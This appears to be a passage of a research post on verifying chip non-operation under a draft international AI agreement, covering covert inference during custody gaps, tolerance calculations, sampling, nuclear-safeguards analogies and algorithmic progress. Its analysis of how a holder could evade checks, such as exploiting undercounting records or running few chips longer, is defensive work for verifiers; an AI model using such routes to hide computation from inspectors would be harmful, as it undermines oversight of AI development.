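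Token budgets can mislead too, because some evaluations count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, mostly from stored results that take little new computation. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* gives 82,770 tokens a second per GB300, counting both kinds. At that rate, a rack would process 7.2 trillion tokens in 14 days, enough for 72,000 attempts of 100 million tokens each. If the same budget covered only generated tokens, the rack could make 1,500 attempts. A verifier has to know which tokens a budget includes before using it to estimate what a rack could do.

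### Training data that outlasts the gap

Answers can also serve as training data. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, many of them generated by R1, and the smaller models became much better at reasoning. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, the set contained four billion tokens. The H200 server in the first table could generate that many in under five days, and the GB300 rack in less than two hours.

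Over the full two weeks, the rack would generate about three-quarters as much text as Covenant-72B's developers used for training. The text's quality limits its value for training more than its quantity does, since a model's answers contain its errors and tend to resemble each other. Generated data is most useful where a computer can check it. The holder can run generated programs against tests or compare calculations with known results, and keep only the answers that pass.

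Reinforcement learning uses answers in a similar way. The model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task, and a scoring program grades them. Training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generating the rollouts can take most of the computation, as it did in INTELLECT-2.

Rollouts lose value faster than ordinary data because they help most in training the model that generated them, or a slightly newer version. A holder therefore could not stockpile a year of rollouts and train on them all at once. But successful solutions remain useful as examples for ordinary fine-tuning, including of a different model.

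Generated data therefore weakens the separation between inference and training. A holder could produce the data during a gap in monitoring and later train on it at a monitored site, where the declared run would leave out the computation used to generate the data. An agreement could count that computation as part of training, but inspectors would then have to find out where the data came from. They could start with reviews of training data, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes among 28 possible checks.

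### What a training limit leaves out

Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating the rack's 818 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the computation needed to read inputs. A training run of that size would be six times the Monitored Threshold, but inference does not count toward a limit on training computation.

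Scher and colleagues chose this deliberately, because their draft is meant to preserve access to current AI while stopping the development of more capable systems. Monitoring under the draft starts by checking whether chips are training a model or running one. Secretly running a rack would still violate the rule that large clusters must be in monitored facilities, as well as any order to keep the chips off.

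### Whether covert inference matters

One reason to worry less is that the holder can usually run the same model lawfully. Shan and colleagues estimate that a GB300 rack can serve V4-Pro for $0.156 per million output tokens. At that rate, the 150 billion tokens in the agent table would cost about $23,000. Few holders would break an international agreement to save that much, and a state could buy more time in a monitored data centre instead.

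The draft also permits some unmonitored inference. Sixteen H200s, which count as 16 H100-equivalents, could provide about 196,000 agent-hours a year, about a seventh of what the rack produces in the two-week gap. Six GB300s would also stay within the computing limit. If these performed as well as they do in a full rack, which is optimistic, they would provide three million agent-hours a year, more than twice the rack's total for the gap. MIRI's proposed memory limit would allow only four, for about two million.

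This argument is convincing for a storeroom with one server, and for ordinary uses such as writing software. It is weaker when the holder wants to do something a monitored data centre would not allow. Scher's checks include monitoring the content of inference for banned research. If inspectors did that at declared sites, secret inference would give the holder privacy that was not available there.

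AI research is the main example. The draft bans some of it, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable models with the same computation. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and possibly all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Copies of a model are easy to make and harder to find than human researchers. A rack of chips running AI agents could then help develop a better training method without breaking any limit on training, and the result might be a few pages of text or code.

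Some of the necessary experiments are small. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that developers had produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. The eight-H100 server can perform that much computation in under four days. If half of a GB300 rack ran agents and the other half ran their experiments, two weeks would provide about 700,000 agent-hours and enough training computation for 43 projects of 10²¹ FLOP each.

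A ban would also make secret work more important relative to lawful work. Scher puts the number of relevant human researchers in the tens of thousands and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls that range speculative. If there were 30,000 researchers before the ban, the remaining effort would equal that of 300 to 3,000 researchers. The rack's two weeks of agent work amount to 700 years of human working hours. That comparison would be alarming if an agent-hour were worth a researcher-hour, but there is no reliable way to convert between the two.

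The evidence that agents can do such research independently is also incomplete. Scher wrote in 2026 that companies are working to automate their researchers' work but that people remain important to it. The expectation of a large shift within several years rests partly on statements by the companies, including one by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki. Companies have reasons to be optimistic about their own products. Scher also works for MIRI, which wants AI development halted.

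Computation may be the bottleneck even if the agents are good. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Agents running on a rack in a storeroom could generate thousands of promising ideas but lack the chips to find out which ones work. Researchers disagree about how much this would slow automated research.

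Covert inference on a single server adds too little to justify much inspection. For racks, how much inspection is justified depends on how capable the available models are, and that can change while the chips sit in storage. A verifier who accepts a two-week gap because today's open models are poor at research should reconsider when a better model comes out, even if neither the chips nor the limits on training have changed.

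## How precise a proof of non-operation must be

A proof of non-operation is evidence that a chip did not run during a custody gap. No such proof will be exact. A record may round running time to the nearest hour, and a test may miss a chip that ran for only an afternoon. The error a verifier can accept depends on how many chips the holder could have run and how much computation would be dangerous.

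### The tolerance

The tolerance is the longest time that every chip in a consignment could run undetected while the total stays below a chosen amount of computation:

tolerance = chosen amount of computation ÷ (number of chips × computation per chip-hour)

Under the default assumptions, a chip-hour yields 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so reaching the Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 702,000 chip-hours, or about 70 hours on each of 10,000 chips. The table gives the tolerance for all three limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

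| H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 183 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 70 hours | 29 days | 293 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 70 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 70 hours |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

The cautious assumptions divide every entry by 2.5, so 10,000 chips could run for only 28 hours before they reached the Strict Threshold.

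A proof must be more precise than the tolerance, because the holder could use any running time the proof fails to detect. If a proof for 10,000 chips could not distinguish a chip that stayed off from one that ran for a day, the holder could get 240,000 chip-hours, or 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a third of the Strict Threshold.

A consignment needs no proof if the gap is shorter than the tolerance, because the holder can't reach the limit even by running every chip the whole time. For a 14-day gap and the Strict Threshold, this exempts consignments of up to about 2,090 chips, or 836 on the cautious assumptions. A weak power supply can also make proof unnecessary, because it limits how many of the chips can run.

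Proof of non-operation can be less precise when it relies on a seal or a location record. Such evidence puts an upper limit on how long the chips could have been out of the verifier's control, and the holder would lose part of that time to set-up. In the bare warehouse, 10,000 chips could be out of sight for about 23 days before they passed the Strict Threshold, but in a wired hall the limit is less than four days. A power meter or a record on the chip measures operating time directly, so the limit is 70 hours in both buildings.

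A holder might also run only some of the chips to save set-up time. Under the cautious assumptions, 1,000 of the 10,000 chips would reach the Strict Threshold in 17 days, including five for set-up, while all 10,000 would need 21 days. The verifier should plan for whichever combination of chip count and set-up time is quickest.

### Dividing a yearly allowance

All of a holder's consignments must share one allowance, because the holder can save a checkpoint of a training run on one consignment and resume the run on the next. Keeping a holder's total below 10²⁴ FLOP a year allows 702,000 chip-hours. If the holder moves 1,000 chips every month, 12,000 chips share that allowance, and the tolerance for each chip falls from 29 days to about 59 hours.

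For a large buyer that receives 5 million H100-equivalents a year, the tolerance would be eight minutes per chip. To run every chip for eight minutes, the holder would have to start 625,000 eight-chip servers. The holder could get the same computation with far less work by running 2,090 chips for two weeks each. A record precise to within a few hours would expose those chips if the verifier read it on every chip or on a large enough sample.

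However, the eight minutes must be the total for the whole trip, not an allowance for each start. If a record left out the first few minutes after every start, the omitted time could add up without limit.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Errors on individual chips matter little if they are independent. Suppose that each chip's record is typically wrong by five hours, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over a large consignment, most of these errors cancel out:

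typical error in the total = typical error per chip × √(number of chips)

For 10,000 chips, this gives 5 × 100, or 500 chip-hours, which is about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the verifier sets an alarm that an honest consignment would trigger one time in 20, the alarm would detect 1,650 hidden chip-hours with 95% probability. That is 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a quarter of the Monitored Threshold, even though no single record could prove that a particular chip ran for five hours.

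Errors add up across chips when every record undercounts. If every record misses the first five hours of running, 10,000 chips can run undetected for a total of 50,000 chip-hours, which yields about 7 × 10²² FLOP. That is a hundred times the random error and seven times the Monitored Threshold. Always rounding down also makes every record undercount, so records should round up.

Real errors often fall between these extremes. For example, records of the same design may all read low in the cold. A correlation of just 1% between the errors of any two chips would raise the typical error in the total from 500 to about 5,000 chip-hours. A verifier should therefore worry more about shared flaws than about the accuracy of each record. Testing more chips of the same kind doesn't remove a shared flaw, but comparing their records with a different kind of evidence, such as an electricity meter, might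 reveal it.

### Subtracting honest running time

Chips also run for legitimate reasons between manufacture and installation. Makers test them, buyers may test them again, and customs officers may turn on a server to check that it is real. The verifier has to subtract this running time as a baseline.

Suppose a maker tests every chip at full load for 48 hours. For 10,000 chips, the tests use 480,000 chip-hours, or 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP. An inspector who read the records on arrival and did not subtract the tests would conclude that the holder had done two-thirds of the computation needed for an illegal training run.

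Subtracting an average test time isn't enough. If tests last between 36 and 60 hours and the verifier doesn't know the time for each chip, the holder could claim 60 hours for every chip. The resulting shared error of up to 24 hours per chip amounts to 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP across all the chips. The verifier can avoid this by reading each chip's record when the custody gap begins and again when it ends, because only the change between the two readings matters.

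The officer should log each check in transit separately, recording which chips ran and for how long, because a one-hour check of all 10,000 chips at full load would use 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than the Monitored Threshold. Checking only a sample of the chips would keep the baseline small.

An agreement may increase the amount of testing. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees describes AI chips with an added security processor that can make verifiable claims about what the chip has done. It recommends that someone other than the manufacturer test every security processor, and that inspectors put about one finished device in 1,000 through extensive further tests. These tests would also add to the chips' legitimate running time, but that time would be well documented.

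### How many chips to test

Testing every chip may cost too much, especially if the test takes hours or damages the chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates how many chips a verifier needs to sample to catch an illegal training run. In Shavit's proposal, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and inspectors later examine a random sample of chips.

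Like Baker's rule for finding missing chips, the calculation starts with the share of chips that took part. If K of N chips ran, the probability that all s chips in a random sample stayed off is (1 − K/N)ˢ. To find at least one chip that ran with probability p, the verifier needs a sample of

s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − K/N)

Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 days takes about 2,090 chips. If these were among 10,000 in a shipment, K/N would be 0.209, and with a perfect test the verifier would need to sample 13 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one that ran. If the test misses half of the chips that ran, the chance of detecting the violation from each sampled chip falls to 0.1045, and the verifier would need to sample 28.

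| Running time per chip | Chips needed for 10²⁴ FLOP | Sample with a perfect test | Sample if the test misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2,090 | 13 | 28 |
| 30 days | 975 | 30 | 60 |
| 90 days | 325 | 91 | 183 |
| 293 days | 100 | 299 | 598 |

On the cautious assumptions, only 836 chips are needed in 14 days, and the samples grow to 35 and 71.

Doubling the sample works only if the test misses chips at random. A test that detects only runs longer than a week would catch the 2,090 chips that ran for two weeks, but it would miss every chip if all 10,000 ran for 70 hours. Sampling therefore lets the verifier test fewer chips, but each test must be just as precise.

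A test that looks for Shavit's saved fingerprints would miss some chips at random, because he assumes that each chip saves one every ten days on average, at random times. A chip that ran for 14 days has a 75% chance of having saved at least one, so the required sample rises from 13 chips to 18. Spreading the work over more chips doesn't help the holder. If all 10,000 chips ran for 70 hours, only a quarter would have a fingerprint, but a sample of 11 would be enough because every chip took part.

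Illicit use of the same chips would be easier to catch in storage than in a working data centre. Shavit has to show that a fingerprint comes from an illegally large run, and one saved early in the run isn't enough because the owner might have stopped before reaching the limit. His guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit. But when the chips are supposed to be off, any fingerprint saved during that time is evidence of a violation.

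Judging by the table, a patient holder would gain a lot by running a few chips for a long time. Shavit reaches the opposite conclusion because he assumes repeated inspections. Under that assumption, making a run a hundred times as long lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. A run that lasts 293 days instead of 14 uses a twentieth as many chips, but inspectors who come every two weeks have about 21 chances to find one. If they tested 13 chips on each visit, they would still have a 94% chance overall. If they tested 13 chips only once, at the end, the chance would be 12%. Inspectors therefore need to sample chips regularly during long storage, not only when the chips leave.

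Regular sampling also helps detect a training run that moves between shipments. Suppose the holder runs 174 chips for two weeks in each of 12 monthly shipments of 10,000 chips. Testing 13 chips from each shipment has a 94% chance of finding at least one of the chips that ran over the year, although the sample from any one shipment has only a 20% chance.

False alarms limit how large a sample can be. If a test wrongly flags 1% of compliant chips, a sample of 13 compliant chips has a 12% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a sample of 299 has a 95% chance. The verifier would need to retest the chips that fail with a slower but more reliable test.

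Sampling chips worldwide can require many inspectors. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million future chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 samples a year. That would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active nuclear inspectors in 2021. For the Strict Threshold, which is a tenth as high, the same method would require about 2,300 inspectors. Focusing on consignments with unexplained gaps would reduce that number considerably.

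Testing a fixed percentage of devices can give false confidence when few are compromised. By Aarne and Petrie's figures, testing one device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of finding a fault in a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. The same rate would give only about a 10% chance with a batch of 100. A verifier should instead base the sample size on the smallest number of chips that could cause harm in the time available.

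### What nuclear safeguards offer

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades, and their terms apply fairly well here. The table uses definitions from the 2022 safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide.

| Nuclear term | Meaning | Counterpart for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | The approximate amount of material at which a nuclear explosive becomes possible | A limit in FLOP |
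| Conversion time | The time needed to turn material into the metal parts of a weapon | Set-up time plus the running time needed to reach the limit |
| Abrupt diversion | Somebody takes a significant quantity at once | One large consignment runs for three days |
| Protracted diversion | Somebody takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity | A model passes from one consignment to the next |
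| Material unaccounted for | The difference between the recorded and measured stock | Chip-hours left after subtracting logged tests |

A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts help determine how thoroughly the IAEA checks a site, and they are as open to dispute as the limits in FLOP. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Adopting that figure would roughly double the number of inspections, which is politically difficult because the agency is short of money. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a report by the American environmental group NRDC, refers to the group's earlier proposal to cut the amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold. Lowering a limit in FLOP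 also usually means more inspection, because halving the limit halves the tolerance.

Timeliness goals determine how often inspectors visit. The IAEA estimates a conversion time of 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The form in which chips are held similarly affects how often they need checking. Chips in a wired hall need more frequent checks than chips in a bare warehouse, and loose modules might take months to use if the holder still had to find host servers.

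When the IAEA estimates conversion times, it assumes that every necessary factory already exists and that the process has been tested. A chip verifier who followed this example would assume that the holder had prepared the building and trained the crews before the chips arrived.

Material unaccounted for, the difference between a nuclear facility's records and its measured stock, is the closest parallel to the problem of measurement error. Factories that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid never measure it perfectly, so the records and the stock rarely agree, and the IAEA tests whether measurement uncertainty can explain the difference. Someone who removes a small amount may hope that inspectors will mistake the loss for ordinary error, and the chance of detection is low if measurements are poor or the amount of material is very large. Moving millions of chips a year creates the same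 risk, because an error of a few minutes per chip adds up to a large total.

The glossary also distinguishes defects by size. In a gross defect, all or most of the material in a container is missing. In a partial defect, some of it remains, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. For chips, the equivalents might be running for the whole gap, for part of it, and for only an hour. A verifier could use a quick, rough test on many chips to detect long runs and a slow, precise test on a few chips to detect short runs.

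The analogy has limits. If a camera fails at a plutonium store, inspectors can measure the stock again to see whether any is missing. But a verifier who loses the record of a chip's running time can't make up for it by counting the chips again, because a count doesn't show whether a chip ran.

Detecting a violation after the fact is also less useful for chips than for nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors try to find a diversion while the state still needs time to build a weapon. By the time a consignment of chips arrives, the holder may already have a finished model, so a check on arrival comes early enough to prevent this only if the training run still needs more shipments. Otherwise, the check can only deter holders who fear the consequences.

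### How better algorithms shrink the tolerance

Computation has become more useful for training AI each year, while plutonium has not become easier to turn into a bomb in the same way. Researchers keep finding methods that produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three a year.

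The rate is disputed. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the trend in more recent data as "much faster", and the highest estimates reach about 60-fold a year. The table shows how these rates would change the tolerance for 10,000 chips if the verifier wanted to prevent a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. The tenfold column illustrates a rate between the two estimates.

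| Years of progress | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 hours | 70 hours | 70 hours |
| 1 | 23 hours | 7 hours | 70 minutes |
| 2 | 8 hours | 42 minutes | 70 seconds |
| 3 | 2.6 hours | 4 minutes | 1 second |

The threefold rate is demanding but manageable. Over five years of use, the tolerance a device must meet would shrink from 70 hours to 17 minutes, so the verifier should choose a device that can meet the 17-minute tolerance.

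At the 60-fold rate, precise proofs would soon stop being useful because small unmonitored clusters could do the same work as the stored chips. After two years, 16 H100s could train the same model in about 12 hours, and the draft lets anyone own that many without monitoring. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about the slower rate, that ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous if progress continued for long enough.

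If the draft's restrictions on AI research worked, progress should be slower than any of these estimates, but nobody knows how much slower. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design most language models use, reduced the necessary computation 7.2-fold by itself. Another discovery that large would cut the 70 hours to less than ten.

Some of this progress would happen before an agreement began. MIRI imagines its draft taking effect one to two years after publication. If efficiency triples each year, 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at publication.

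The draft's limits count operations, not capability, so better algorithms do not change them automatically, but negotiators can lower them. The draft allows the head of its inspectorate to change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would likewise let the international agency lower its limit to compensate for better algorithms. A tenfold cut in the Strict Threshold would immediately reduce the tolerance for 10,000 chips from 70 hours to seven, and existing records on those chips might not be precise enough.

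### Whether sixteen chips is too strict a limit

How precise a proof is worth requiring also depends on how much computation an agreement leaves unmonitored elsewhere. Critics have called the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents both too high and too low.

One objection is that the limit is much too low. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation in 16-bit format would take almost 2,000 years to match a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 chips would need about 50 years. On this view, since models trained with that much computation have not caused a catastrophe, the draft burdens small owners for little benefit.

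But the draft is meant to stop much smaller runs. Its Strict Threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times lower than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and using 8-bit format halves the time again. On the draft's assumptions, 16 chips would reach the threshold in two years and 64 chips in six months. MIRI defends such a low threshold by arguing that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take.

The objection is therefore about the Strict Threshold. If negotiators set it at 10²⁶ FLOP, 16 chips would need 200 years to reach it, so the limit on clusters would be needlessly strict. If they set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit of 64 chips would be too loose.

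The 16-chip limit could instead be too high. Scher and colleagues say it may have to fall to eight, and MIRI later added the memory limit because many small clusters could train together. But a lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find and those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably, though it thinks a two-year run on one might still attract attention.

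The limit on cluster size suggests a sensible minimum standard of precision for custody gaps. A cluster of 16 chips can run for about 140,000 chip-hours a year without an inspector, which is equivalent to running 10,000 stored chips for 14 hours each. A proof precise to within 14 hours would therefore leave the holder no more unmonitored computation than one permitted cluster provides in a year. The figure would be seven hours with a limit of eight chips and 56 hours with a limit of 64. Requiring precision to within minutes makes sense only if the agreement also controls small clusters more tightly, or if the holder has many consignments that share one allowance.

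### What seals and records have to resolve

Seals, location records and running-time records provide different evidence, so they need different precision. The table shows the most undetected time a consignment can have while staying below 10²³ FLOP on the cautious assumptions. That limit is a tenth of the Strict Threshold, so ten consignments of the same size in a year would just reach the threshold. The second and third rows include set-up time of one day to restart a wired hall and five days to install 1,000 chips in a bare building.

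| Undetected time | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time per chip | 28 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
| Time since somebody opened a seal in a wired hall | 2 days | 27 hours | 24 hours |
| Length of a stop at a bare building | 6 days | 6 days | 6 days |

The last row stays the same because a holder with more chips could still install only 1,000 of them.

An intact seal is useful only if the chips could not have run behind it. Loose modules in a crate probably could not have, but chips in a container with its own power and cooling probably could, so the seal has to cover the electrical connection as well as the door. If a seal is broken and there is no record of when, the verifier has to assume that the chips were available from the last inspection onwards. The verifier only needs to know the day the seal was broken if the chips are in a bare building,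 but needs to know the hour if they are in a wired hall. If the operator could restart the hall in less than a day, even the hour might be too coarse for 100,000 chips.

Location records need the least precision because installing chips takes days. One position reading a day would reveal a six-day stop at an unfamiliar building. If an earlier consignment had left cables and cooling equipment there, set-up might take only two days, and the verifier would want a reading every few hours. Location records don't reveal chips running in a moving container or in the hall where they are supposed to be stored.

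Running-time records have to be the most precise, but they also apply in all of these places. The verifier needs to know the running time to within a day for a single consignment of 1,000 chips, to within hours for 10,000 chips, and to within minutes for 100,000. A record that counted operations instead of hours would be better, because the verifier would no longer have to guess the number format and utilisation.
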